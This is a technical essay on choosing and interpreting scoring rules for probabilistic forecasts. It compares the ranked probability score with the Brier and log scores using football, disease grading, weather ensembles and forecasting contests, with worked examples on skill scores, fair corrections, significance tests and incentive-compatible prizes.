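The RPS owes much of its popularity in football to Constantinou and Fenton's 2012 paper, *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting*. They argue that a draw lies between a home win and an away win, because visitors who trail by one goal need one more to draw and two more to win. They conclude that when the home side wins, a score should penalize probability on an away win more heavily than probability on a draw. They found nine earlier studies that had scored football forecasts, none of which used a score that took this order into account.

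To test the scores, they invented five matches, each with a result and two forecasts, α and β. They considered α the better forecast in every match. The table shows the examples as Wheatcroft reproduces them, with probabilities in the order home win, draw, away win. Each score cell gives α's score and then β's.

| Match | Forecast α | Forecast β | Result | RPS | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
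| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | Home win | 0 / 0.010 | 0 / 0.020 | 0 / 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Home win | 0.050 / 0.313 | 0.060 / 0.375 | 0.223 / 0.693 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Draw | 0.245 / 0.370 | 0.735 / 0.860 | 1.204 / 1.204 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.6, 0.15, 0.25 | Home win | 0.183 / 0.223 | 0.245 / 0.245 | 0.511 / 0.511 |
| 5 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | Home win | 0.195 / 0.200 | 0.304 / 0.240 | 0.562 / 0.511 |

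Only the RPS puts α ahead in all five matches. The Brier score ties α and β in match four, and the log score ties them in matches three and four. Both scores put β ahead in match five.

Match five is the contentious one because β gave the actual result more probability. At the threshold between a home win and a draw, the squared gaps are 0.43² = 0.185 for α and 0.40² = 0.160 for β. At the threshold between a draw and an away win, they are 0.10² = 0.010 and 0.20² = 0.040. The totals are 0.195 for α and 0.200 for β, so α scores better by 0.005, since lower is better. The Brier score compares the categories one by one, so it penalizes α heavily for giving a draw 33%.

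Constantinou and Fenton defend the verdict with a lay bet, here a bet that the away side will not win. Forecast α gives that bet a 90% chance of winning and β gives it 80%, so α was the better guide for a gambler who placed the bet and won. Their 2011 manuscript used more extreme numbers, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for α and 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35 for β, which make the bet look more persuasive. They don't present the RPS as the only acceptable score, and they warn that a more accurate model won't necessarily make a profit.

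A small change in the probabilities can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Wheatcroft notes that this happens in match five if α's draw probability falls to 0.30 and its away-win probability rises by the same amount. The RPS of α then rises to 0.202, just worse than β's 0.200.

### Wheatcroft's reply

Wheatcroft's main objection is that one result can't show which forecast was better. In match one, α is certain of a home win, and the home side wins. But if β's probabilities were the true ones, 90% for a home win and 10% for a draw, α would be wrong to call a home win certain, even though it was the most likely result. Which forecast is better depends on the true probabilities, which the five examples don't specify.

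This objection is correct, and it makes match five a much less striking example. Suppose the home side's true chance of winning is 60%. Then α has the better expected RPS if the true chance of an away win is below 14.6%. The cut-off is 14.0% for the Brier score and 14.2% for the log score. The choice of score therefore changes which forecast does better on the single home win, but it makes little difference to which does better on average over many such matches.

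They disagree more when the true probabilities are far from both forecasts. Wheatcroft gives the example of a certain home win. α still gets the better RPS, although it gave a home win less probability than β did, and he considers this a weakness. A defender of the RPS could answer that α was closer to the truth about an away win, giving it 10% against β's 20%.

He answers the lay-bet argument by saying that a gambler who wants to bet against an away win should add the home-win and draw probabilities and score the resulting yes-or-no forecast separately. A forecasting system may be good at estimating the chance of an away win but poor at telling home wins from draws. The advice is sensible for someone who makes only that bet, but someone who makes decisions at both thresholds needs a way to combine the two scores, and the RPS is one way.

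### Two simulations

Wheatcroft then asked how quickly each score identifies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In his first simulation, he took each of the five pairs in turn. For every match in a series, he chose α or β at random as the true distribution and drew a result from it. One forecaster always issued the true distribution and the other issued the wrong one. He counted a score as successful if it gave the first forecaster the better average after n matches.

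In match five, the log score did better than the RPS and the Brier score for almost every length of series, and those two did about equally well. In match two, the log score did slightly better throughout.

Match one shows the effect of an infinite penalty. A draw occurs only when β is the truth, and the other forecaster has then called a home win certain. On the RPS, a draw puts that forecaster behind by 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, but each home win when β is the truth gains them 0.01, so twenty such wins more than cancel one draw. On the log score, the forecaster can never recover from a draw, so the log score does clearly better in long series.

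In match four, the log and Brier scores had a distinct advantage over the RPS. The two forecasts differ only in how they divide 40% between a draw and an away win. Both give a home win the same probability, so a home win is no evidence about which forecast is right. After a home win, the two forecasts get the same log score and the same Brier score, but α's RPS is better by 0.04, whether or not α is the right forecast. Six matches in ten therefore add only noise to the RPS comparison. By a normal approximation, a 95% chance of identifying the right forecaster takes about 105 matches with the log or Brier score and about 170 with the RPS.

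The log score did worse only in very short series in match three, probably because of how Wheatcroft counted ties. In a series of one match, a draw gives both forecasters the same log score because both gave it a 30% probability. The log score therefore picks the right forecaster 47.5% of the time and ties 30% of the time. Settling the ties by coin toss raises its success rate to 62.5%, the same as the RPS's.

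The second simulation used more realistic probabilities, taken from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches, though the paper's table of leagues adds up to 32,820. Wheatcroft inverted the odds and rescaled them to add up to 100%, which removes the bookmaker's margin. He picked one match's probabilities at random as the truth and drew a result from them. For the imperfect forecast, he randomly picked another match whose probabilities differed from the truth by less than a set limit, on average across the three results. He repeated this for limits of 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percentage points and for series of different lengths.

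With the two smaller limits, the log score identified the true probabilities most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. The gaps were widest in long series. With the two larger limits, the Brier score and the RPS generally did not differ significantly, but the log score still tended to do significantly better than both. Wheatcroft concluded that football forecasters should use the log score.

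### When every forecaster is wrong

In both simulations, one of the two candidates always had exactly the true probabilities, which favours the log score. In that situation, it is natural to compare the candidates by multiplying together the probabilities each gave to the outcomes that occurred, then taking the ratio of the two products. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between their total log scores. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) connects this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma states that when one of two fully specified distributions is true, no test between them has a better chance of detecting the alternative, at a given rate of false alarms, than a test based on this ratio.

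So the log score won largely because of how the simulations were designed. They still measure how much worse the RPS does in that setting, which matters when two good forecasters are close together. Lerch and colleagues add that small departures from the assumptions reduce the ratio test's power only a little, so the log score should keep its advantage if one forecaster is nearly right.

They also ran an experiment in which neither candidate forecast was right. The outcomes came from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. One candidate was a normal distribution, and the other was an equal mixture of that normal distribution and the true one. Every proper score should favour the mixture in the long run. In samples of 100 outcomes, a significance test based on the CRPS favoured the mixture more often than one based on the log score. This is a single constructed case with a continuous outcome,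 but it shows that the log score doesn't always need fewer outcomes to identify the better forecast.

Wheatcroft accepts that real forecasters never have exactly the true probabilities, but he largely left to later work the question of which imperfect forecasts each score favours. That question is more important, because the scores can disagree about imperfect forecasts however much data there is. If the true probabilities in match five were 85% for a home win, 10% for a draw and 5% for an away win, both forecasts would be badly wrong. Over many such matches, α would have the better average RPS and β the better average Brier and log scores.

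Neither ranking is wrong. Forecast α is closer to the true 5% chance of an away win, giving 10% against β's 20%, while β is closer to the true 85% chance of a home win, giving 60% against α's 57%. Which forecast is more useful depends on what the user wants to know.

### Making other scores sensitive to distance

A score can take the order of the outcomes into account without using squared errors. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation*, construct families of strictly proper scores that do this. They start from the power family, which includes the Brier score, and the pseudospherical family. The log score is a limiting case of both. Their versions can also measure a forecast against a chosen baseline, such as the usual shares of home wins, draws and away wins in football, whereas ordinary scores in effect assume a default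 baseline.

The simplest way to build such a score is to take any strictly proper score for yes-or-no events, apply it at each threshold and add the results. The result is strictly proper for the same reason as the RPS. Lerch and colleagues describe a version for continuous quantities that uses the log score in this way. For match five, the category version is

α: −log 0.57 − log 0.90 = 0.667

β: −log 0.60 − log 0.80 = 0.734

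so α does better, as it does under the RPS. This score penalizes misplaced certainty at a threshold without limit, and it still distinguishes near misses from far ones. It is no longer local, and a gap between two forecasters no longer translates into the relative probability they gave to what happened. It also has the defect that the RPS showed in match four, because a home win again moves the scores although it contains no evidence. These alternatives are worth considering when the order matters and so do small probabilities, but a reader will find fewer published results to compare them with.

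### Grading disease

Medical grading offers a clearer reason to count distance than football does. If a healthy patient is graded "severe", a doctor may start unnecessary treatment, while a one-grade error often matters less. To find out which score best picks out serious errors, Galdran tested all three on two sets of images. One contains 17,270 heart images, graded on a three-point scale for narrowing of the aortic valve. The other contains retinal images (53,576 in the test set), graded on a five-point scale for damage caused by diabetes. After training a neural network on each task, Galdran removed the test images with the worst scores, a few at a time, and measured how well the network graded the rest. The better a score picks out serious errors, the faster the grading of the remaining images should improve.

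The main metric was quadratic-weighted kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of grades and penalizes errors by the square of their distance. Summarised over the whole removal process, removal by RPS scored 14.76 on the heart images, compared with 13.56 for the log score and 13.46 for the Brier score (higher is better). On the retinal images, the figures were 17.81 for RPS, 17.44 for the log score and 17.36 for the Brier score.

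A distance-sensitive score did best, as expected, because the measure used to compare the scores also penalizes distance. The individual cases are more informative. The retinal forecast with the worst RPS put most of its probability on grade 5 for an eye in grade 1. The one with the worst log score predicted grade 2 for an eye in grade 1. A hospital auditing a grading system would probably want to see the first forecast sooner.

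*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) uses the RPS to produce a range of plausible grades through conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's output into a set of answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate. The user calculates the RPS of the model's forecasts on past cases with known grades, and finds a cut-off that about 90% of the scores don't exceed. For a new patient, the user calculates what the RPS would be for each possible grade if that grade were correct, and keeps every grade whose score is within the cut-off. If new cases resemble the old ones, the set contains the correct grade at least 90% of the time on average, though not necessarily for every type of patient.

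That guarantee holds for other scores too, but with the RPS, the set also never has gaps. Moving the supposed outcome from grade k to grade k + 1 changes only the term at threshold k, from (1 − Pₖ)² to Pₖ², a change of 2Pₖ − 1. The score therefore falls while the cumulative probability is below one half and rises once it is above. It is lowest at the median of the forecast, so the grades within any cut-off form an unbroken run around the median.

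The paper's example is a patient with advanced melanoma whom some physicians expect to survive less than a year and others much more than five. A set containing only those two extremes would look odd and understate the uncertainty. In tests on image and tabular data, the method achieved a good balance between the width of the sets and how far off they were when they were wrong.

However, centring the set on the median has a drawback when the probability is split between the outer grades. Suppose a model gives four grades probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%. The RPS is 0.655 if either middle grade is correct and 0.755 if either outer grade is. With a cut-off of 0.70, the set contains only the two middle grades, which have a combined probability of 10%. This set would be a poor basis for treatment, although the overall success rate can still be 90% if the sets for other patients contain the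 correct grade often enough.

### A procedure for choosing

The choice depends first on whether a near miss is better than a far one for the person who will use the forecasts. It usually is for a doctor grading disease, but not for a gambler who backs a home win, because the stake is lost whether the match ends in a draw or an away win. If the order matters, the RPS should be the main score, but it weights all thresholds equally, and that may not be reasonable. A home side gets three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a defeat, so someone forecasting league points might give more weight to the threshold between a win and a draw. If the order doesn't matter, the log score is the natural main score, with the Brier score as an alternative where an unlimited penalty would be inappropriate. If only one threshold matters, that yes-or-no question should be scored by itself.

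The next step is to check the forecasts for zero probabilities. A zero that expresses a real claim of impossibility can stand, and the log score will penalize it if the claim is false. If zeros come from rounding or too few simulations, it is better to change the forecasting method, before the outcomes are known, so that it gives unlikely categories some probability. When that isn't possible, it is better to rank forecasters by a bounded score and report how often an outcome occurred that a forecaster had given zero probability.

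The choice also depends on the number of forecasts. With only a few dozen, the log score may make better use of the data when at least one forecaster is close to the truth, but a single outcome with a very low forecast probability can determine its average. If removing the worst case changes the order of the forecasters, the data are too few to support a ranking by log score. Evaluators should choose the main score before looking at the results, since trying all three gives them three chances to find a favourable one.

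For ordered categories, it is best to report the RPS and the log score together, with the RPS broken down by threshold. Each part is then a Brier score for a question that a user might ask. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021) similarly uses the RPS and the log score for match results, and the Brier and log scores for yes-or-no events such as whether a shot becomes a goal.

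Percentage gaps aren't comparable across scores, and readers need to know exactly which forecasts each score refers to. In *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) report that their model trailed probabilities from the betting market by 2.82% on the Brier score, 2.23% on the RPS and 1.35% on the log score. The smallest percentage doesn't mean that the model came closest on the log score, because the denominator of each percentage includes an unavoidable part that differs between scores. The Brier figure also comes from a separate evaluation of the team ratings, not from the probabilities of the three results.

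If the RPS and the log score rank two forecasters differently, comparing the forecasters' performance at each threshold and the lowest probabilities they gave to actual outcomes can help explain why. A forecaster with the better RPS and the worse log score has often done well at most thresholds but given very little probability to a few things that happened. Whether that should rule the forecaster out depends on how much those few events matter to the user.

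## Comparing forecasters without being misled

A forecaster with a mean RPS of 0.35 can be worse than one with a mean of 0.42. Suppose the first forecaster covers places where the same rainfall category occurs most years, and quoting the long-run frequencies would have scored 0.33. The second covers places where the category varies more, and the frequencies would have scored 0.44. Only the second forecaster did better than the long-run frequencies.

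A comparison should use only questions that every forecaster answered. If forecasters can choose which questions to skip, an organiser can announce beforehand that a missing forecast will be scored as the reference forecast, so that nobody gains by avoiding hard questions.

### The reference forecast

The reference should be a forecast that anyone could have issued at the time, and it has to be checked for errors. In 2021 the World Meteorological Organization ran a contest for rainfall and temperature forecasts several weeks ahead, and its organisers supplied a benchmark built from the European weather centre's model. *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* found that the benchmark's three rainfall probabilities sometimes didn't add up to 1, because the code mishandled missing values. For rainfall in weeks five and six, the faulty benchmark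 scored 4.1% worse than a forecast of equal thirds, while the corrected one scored 1.9% worse, so any entrant compared with the faulty version looked better than it should have.

An outdated reference causes a similar problem. Suppose warming has changed the true chances of a cold, normal and warm season from a third each to 20%, 30% and 50%. A forecaster who issues those three figures every time can't tell one season from another, but knowing the trend gives them an expected RPS of 0.410, which is 10% better than the 0.456 for equal thirds. The best temperature model in the same study improved on equal thirds by 6.9% in 2020, but warm outcomes were unusually common that year, so the trend may account for some of its advantage.

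### The skill score and its critics

These percentages are skill scores. The ranked probability skill score is

RPSS = 1 − (forecaster's mean RPS) / (reference's mean RPS).

If a forecast of equal thirds has an average RPS of 0.444 and a forecaster averages 0.400, the forecaster's RPSS is 1 − 0.400/0.444 = 0.10. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. Dividing every RPS by the number of categories doesn't change the RPSS, which helps when authors use different scales.

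Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that forecasters usually cannot reach the top of this scale. A score of 1 requires assigning probability 1 to every outcome that occurs. If the best probabilities anyone could issue would have an average RPS of 0.40 in the example, the highest attainable RPSS is 0.10, and a forecaster at 0.09 is close to the best possible score. A fairer scale would end at the score of those best probabilities, but nobody knows that score.

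Wheatcroft also objects that the ratio is biased in small samples. He takes two forecasters whose errors come from the same normal distribution and compares their mean squared errors over N forecasts. The expected skill score should be 0, but it is −2/(N − 2), or −0.11 for 20 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. This happens because the reference's average is in the denominator, where an unusually low value changes the ratio more than an equally unusual high one. In simulations, he also found bias in the skill-score forms of the Brier and log scores, but none in the difference between two averages. The objection matters little where the reference's average is known in advance. Apart from ties, M6's uniform forecast averages 0.80 every month, so the skill score there is only a rescaled difference between averages.

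He also argues that the ratio discards whatever meaning the original score had. This matters most for the log score, whose differences convert into relative probabilities, and less for the RPS, whose values have less meaning to begin with.

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, note that skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster can expect a better skill score by misreporting their belief. This risk is greatest when an evaluator calculates a skill score for each question and then averages them. Suppose the reference always gives drought a 20% chance. Its squared error is 0.64 if drought comes and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes an error in a drought-free year count 16 times as much as an equal error in a drought year. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% then gets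 the best expected skill score by reporting about 6%.

If we divide only once, after averaging over many questions, the denominator is nearly constant and the incentive to misreport nearly disappears, which is why Wilson (2008) calls skill scores asymptotically proper. The order of averaging and dividing can also change whether a forecaster appears better than the reference. If the reference scores 0.4 and 1.2 on two questions and a forecaster scores 0.6 and 0.8, the skill score of the averages is 0.125, but the average of the two skill scores is −0.083.

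The safest report gives both mean scores and their difference, with the skill score beside them for readers who want a percentage.

### Why small ensembles score badly

Weather services often obtain probabilities by running a model several times from slightly different starting conditions and counting the outcomes. If three of ten runs produce a wet season, they forecast a 30% chance of one. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is called a member.

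Take m members drawn independently from the true distribution. At a threshold where the true cumulative probability is F, the proportion of members below it is right on average but varies from one ensemble to the next, with variance F(1 − F)/m. This variance adds to the unavoidable part of the expected score, F(1 − F), to give

F(1 − F) + F(1 − F)/m = (1 + 1/m) F(1 − F).

The factor is the same at every threshold, so it applies to the whole RPS. A 10-member ensemble has an expected score 10% worse than the same distribution stated exactly. With 51 members, the expected score is 2% worse.

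In a skill score, the penalty for having few members can make a good model look useless. If a reliable model's exact probabilities would have a skill of 0.05, a ten-member ensemble from it has an expected skill of 1 − 1.1 × 0.95 = −0.045. With ten members, the model needs a true skill above 1/11 to beat the long-run frequencies on average. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, point out that one system may appear better than another only because it has more members.

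One remedy is to handicap the reference by scoring its long-run frequencies as if they had also been estimated from m random draws. Tippett (2008), in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*, proves that this recovers the skill of an infinitely large ensemble if the model is reliable. If the model is overconfident, the corrected skill score is too high. In his simulation of a very overconfident model, the corrected score was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

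### The fair correction

Small ensembles also create a bad incentive for model builders, because the plain score favours overconfident models until the ensemble is large. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, takes an event with a true probability of 1/4 and a single-member ensemble. If the member is a random draw from the truth, the expected Brier score is 3/8. If it always says the event won't happen, the expected score is 1/4. With two members, the best-scoring model still never produces the event. With four, it produces the event 17% of the time, and with eight, 21%.

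The fair correction subtracts the expected penalty. If P is the proportion of members under a threshold, the corrected term is

(P − O)² − P(1 − P)/(m − 1),

where O is 1 or 0 as before. On average P(1 − P) is slightly smaller than F(1 − F), by the factor (m − 1)/m, so dividing it by m − 1 gives exactly F(1 − F)/m. Here F need only be the probability in the model's own distribution, not the true one, so the correction works for unreliable models as well.

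Suppose two of an ensemble's ten members forecast a dry season, five near normal and three wet, and the season is wet. The plain RPS is 0.53. The correction is (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3)/9 = 0.041, so the fair RPS is 0.53 − 0.041 = 0.489. To estimate the score of a 50-member ensemble from the same model, Ferro and colleagues multiply the correction by (50 − 10)/50 before subtracting it, which gives 0.497.

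The fair score estimates how good the model's underlying distribution is. It suits a centre deciding which model to develop, or comparing an 11-member trial with a 51-member operational system. The plain score, not the fair score, is right for a user who will act on the ten-member probabilities, because their sampling error affects that user. The plain score is also right for probabilities that come directly from a person or a statistical model, with no ensemble members to count. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) makes the same distinction for the log score: a probability distribution derived from an ensemble should get the standard score if it is judged as a probability forecast.

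The correction also depends on the members being independent, or at least uncorrelated, draws given the starting conditions. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compared a ten-member benchmark with 200 members that broke this condition because they were generated from a smaller set. The study therefore reduced the 200 members to ten quantiles. This matched the benchmark's size but probably still gave the quantiles an advantage, because for a normal distribution, ten random draws raise the expected CRPS by 10%, whereas ten evenly spaced quantiles raise it by less than 1%.

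Post-processing can break the condition less visibly. In *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, Roberts (2026) studies a simple adjustment that moves each member according to the ensemble's average, which makes the members depend on one another. He derives the adjustment that gives the best expected fair CRPS. For a ten-member ensemble that is already perfectly reliable, with equal variance in the predictable and unpredictable parts, this adjustment stretches the members' distances from their average by 23%, which improves the expected score but makes the forecasts worse. Roberts finds the same fault in a neural network that passes information between members, and avoids it by using a network that processes each member separately.

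The correction may matter little in routine comparisons. Ferro examined two seasonal rainfall forecasts and found that it lowered their scores by about 5% and left their ranking by CRPS unchanged. The standard errors were several times larger than the corrections.

### Equal scores, different faults

Two forecasters can reach the same average by quite different routes. To see how, take one threshold and group a forecaster's answers by the probability stated. The mean squared gap then splits into three parts:

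calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, so it is high when the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

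The table shows two invented forecasters who answered the same 80 questions. The event happened 40 times.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecast, and how often the event followed | 30%; 12 of 40 | 10%; 10 of 40 |
| Higher forecast, and how often the event followed | 70%; 28 of 40 | 90%; 30 of 40 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0.0400 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
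| Mean squared gap | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but B separates the cases better, although its probabilities are too extreme. If B is miscalibrated in the same way next year, a user can read 10% as 25% and 90% as 75%, which lowers the mean squared gap to 0.1875. No such relabelling improves A. Someone choosing a forecaster to work with for years should therefore prefer B, but a user who can't adjust the forecasts has no reason to prefer B on this score.

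For the full RPS, the analyst repeats the calculation at each threshold and adds the results. In the sub-seasonal study, the European centre's raw probabilities were too sharp, and neural networks that produced less sharp ones raised the rainfall skill for weeks three and four from −0.004 to 0.024. The networks also used information from other places and variables, so the gain can't all be credited to recalibration.

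Small groups make resolution look better than it is. A forecaster who knows nothing but uses eight different probabilities across 80 questions, each with an even chance of either outcome, has an expected resolution of 0.25 × 7/80 = 0.022, over half of A's. This chance variation also adds to the calibration error. With little data, a few wide groups work better, even though the split is then only approximate.

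### How many forecasts a small difference needs

Differences between good forecasters are usually small compared with the luck in any one outcome. You can measure that luck by subtracting one forecaster's score from another's on each question and studying the differences.

Suppose a forecaster can tell each season whether the odds lean slightly wet or slightly dry. In a wet-leaning season, the true chances are 25% dry, 35% near normal and 40% wet. The forecaster gives exactly these probabilities, and a rival always gives each category one third.

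| Outcome | Chance | RPS, informed forecast | RPS, equal thirds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 25% | 0.7225 | 0.5556 | −0.1669 |
| Near normal | 35% | 0.2225 | 0.2222 | −0.0003 |
| Wet | 40% | 0.4225 | 0.5556 | 0.1331 |
| Average | | 0.4275 | 0.4389 | 0.0114 |

Dry-leaning seasons are the mirror image. The informed forecaster's advantage averages 0.0114, and its standard deviation from season to season is 0.118, ten times as large. The standard error of the average over n independent seasons is 0.118/√n. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the advantage must be about 2.8 standard errors, so

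n = (2.8 × 0.118 / 0.0114)² ≈ 840.

This forecaster has a skill score of 0.026, similar to the 0.024 for rainfall above, and demonstrating that skill at one place would take 840 seasons of forecasts. Without pairing, when the two forecasters answer separate sets of questions, each would need more than four times as many.

When the differences are independent, a bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a normal distribution. The analyst draws n differences at random from the list, with replacement, averages them, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of these averages. Wheatcroft recommends resampling the raw differences rather than the skill score, because the skill score's bias would make the reference look better too often.

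### Questions that share their luck

Consecutive score differences are often correlated. The sub-seasonal study scored a forecast every week, but each forecast covered two weeks, so consecutive forecasts overlapped by a week. The Diebold–Mariano test accounts for this by dividing the average difference by a standard error that includes the correlations between nearby differences as well as their variance. If each difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the next one and none with later ones, the variance of the average rises by a factor of about 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and the analyst needs 60% more forecasts for the same precision.

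Questions settled on the same day can be a more serious problem. If a forecaster favours technology shares and the sector jumps, dozens of that forecaster's scores improve together. When 100 score differences have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as 100/(1 + 99ρ) independent ones, or about nine if ρ = 0.1. A contest that settles 100 questions on each of 12 dates has 1,200 scores, but the sound procedure is to average within each date and test the 12 averages. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole dates. Twelve dates are too few for the bootstrap to be very dependable, and the sample is still only 12 dates whichever test is used.

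Weather services face the same difficulty when they pool data from different places to get around the 840-season problem, because neighbouring places have similar weather. *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* covers the whole globe, but its authors warn that one year of weekly forecasts isn't enough to establish which regions the forecasts have skill in.

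The more forecasters you compare, the more likely it is that at least one will beat the reference significantly by luck. If 20 forecasters are exactly as good as the reference, and each has a 2.5% chance of doing this, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will, assuming their luck is independent. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) lists tests for this problem, including White's reality check and the model confidence set, which keeps every model that can't be statistically distinguished from the best.

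Goulet Coulombe proposes treating the differences from a benchmark as an investor treats returns, looking at their bad runs as well as their average. In forecasts of US economic growth one quarter ahead, several models reduced the average squared error more than a survey of professional forecasters did, but the survey's failures against the benchmark were much milder. A central bank might reasonably prefer the survey for that reason, which a significance test on the averages wouldn't show.

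### Which questions decide the average

An average score counts each question once, but some questions can produce much larger score differences than others. Bolin and Wallin show that the CRPS gives more importance to the most uncertain quantities. Suppose rainfall has a standard deviation of 50 mm in one region and 5 mm in another, and a forecaster's mean is too high by half a standard deviation in both. The expected CRPS penalty is 3.5 mm in the first region and 0.35 mm in the second. A rival who is better in the first region will probably have the better average, even if they are much worse in the second. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, gives the example of share returns, since markets alternate between calm and volatile periods.

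Categories based on ranks or on the local record remove much of this effect, because both regions then have the same three categories. Some imbalance remains. The RPS hardly penalizes errors in very small probabilities, so thresholds where the outcome is uncertain have more influence on the score.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the average is for. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting disease cases by county, where larger quantities should count for more because treating all counties alike would give extra weight to people in small ones. For cases where equal treatment is the aim, they propose a scaled CRPS, which divides the expected distance to the outcome by the forecast's spread and adds a penalty for spread. The log score also treats the two regions alike, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

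For the RPS, the simplest precaution is to report results separately for groups of questions chosen in advance. An evaluator can also weight the questions, as long as the weights don't depend on the forecasts or the outcomes. This allows dividing by the reference's expected score on each question, but not by the score it actually got, which depends on the outcome, as the drought example showed.

### When only the winner gets a prize

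Forecasters get their best expected proper score by reporting what they believe, but contestants often want something else, such as a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes one forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting 95% instead, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance. By their own estimate, the exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score by 0.0225 but quadruples their chance of winning.

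In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed this kind of rivalry and found that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. Contestants have worked this out too. Andrew Landgraf, who won the 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to forecast the US college basketball tournament, modelled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

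The RPS does not prevent this, since each of its thresholds is a question of this type. No other fixed formula for choosing a winner prevents it either. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without chance can always make the honest report strictly best. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the true one.

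Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters and one event, A's chance of winning is

½ + ½ (B's Brier score − A's Brier score).

A can't control B's score, so A maximises the chance of winning by minimising A's own expected Brier score, which means reporting honestly. In the example, the 80% forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by being honest and 49.4% by reporting 95%. With a single event, the prize is therefore nearly a coin toss. With many events, the organiser can hold one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of choosing the most accurate forecaster approaches certainty as the number of events grows. However, honesty is guaranteed to be best only if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which isn't the case for share returns over the same month.

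Few contests use such lotteries, so some bold entries are likely to appear near the top of a leaderboard, particularly when there were many contestants and few independent questions. Other bold entries will end up near the bottom. A sponsor who wants to hire a forecaster, not just award a prize, can test the leading entrants on new questions and pay each according to their own score.

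## Which decisions a lower score speaks for

Following the forecaster with the lower mean RPS will leave a large group of users with a certain mix of decisions better off overall, and the scores measure by how much. But even if the comparison was fair, it may not benefit an individual user, such as a grower or a reservoir manager.

### From one user's regret to the RPS

A grower will lose 1 unit if the season's rainfall falls at or below a threshold, but can avoid the loss by paying c beforehand, perhaps for irrigation. Because the loss is 1, c is also the grower's cost–loss ratio. If the forecast gives rainfall that low a probability P, going unprotected costs P on average, so the grower protects when P is above c.

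The grower's regret is the amount paid beyond what someone who knew the outcome would have paid.

| | Rainfall at or below the threshold (O = 1) | Rainfall above it (O = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Grower protects (P above c) | Pays c; regret 0 | Pays c; regret c |
| Grower does not protect | Pays 1; regret 1 − c | Pays 0; regret 0 |

Now take many growers who all see the same forecast, with values of c spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the rain comes, the growers with c below P have paid for nothing, and the average regret is

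∫ c dc from 0 to P = P²/2.

If it doesn't come, the growers with c above P are unprotected, and the average regret is

∫ (1 − c) dc from P to 1 = (1 − P)²/2.

Both results equal (P − O)²/2, half the squared error at that threshold. For example, if P = 0.3 and there is plenty of rain, 30% of the growers protect needlessly, at an average cost of 0.15 each. Averaged over all growers, the cost is 0.045, which is half the squared error of 0.09.

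Adding up the thresholds gives

RPS = 2 × Σ ∫ regretₖ(c) dc, summed over the thresholds k, with c running from 0 to 1.

A lower mean RPS therefore means lower average regret and lower average expense for users spread evenly over thresholds and cost–loss ratios. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, point out that regret and expense differ by an amount that depends only on the outcome, so the difference between two forecasters is the same on either measure.

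The group already includes users who fear rainfall above the threshold, because protecting against it at a cost of c produces the same regret as protecting against rainfall at or below the threshold at a cost of 1 − c.

The formula also converts a score into average regret per decision. M6's uniform forecast averages 0.80 as a plain sum over four thresholds, so its average regret is 0.80/8 = 0.10. An entrant who scores 0.01 lower reduces these users' average regret by 0.00125, which is 0.125% of the loss at stake.

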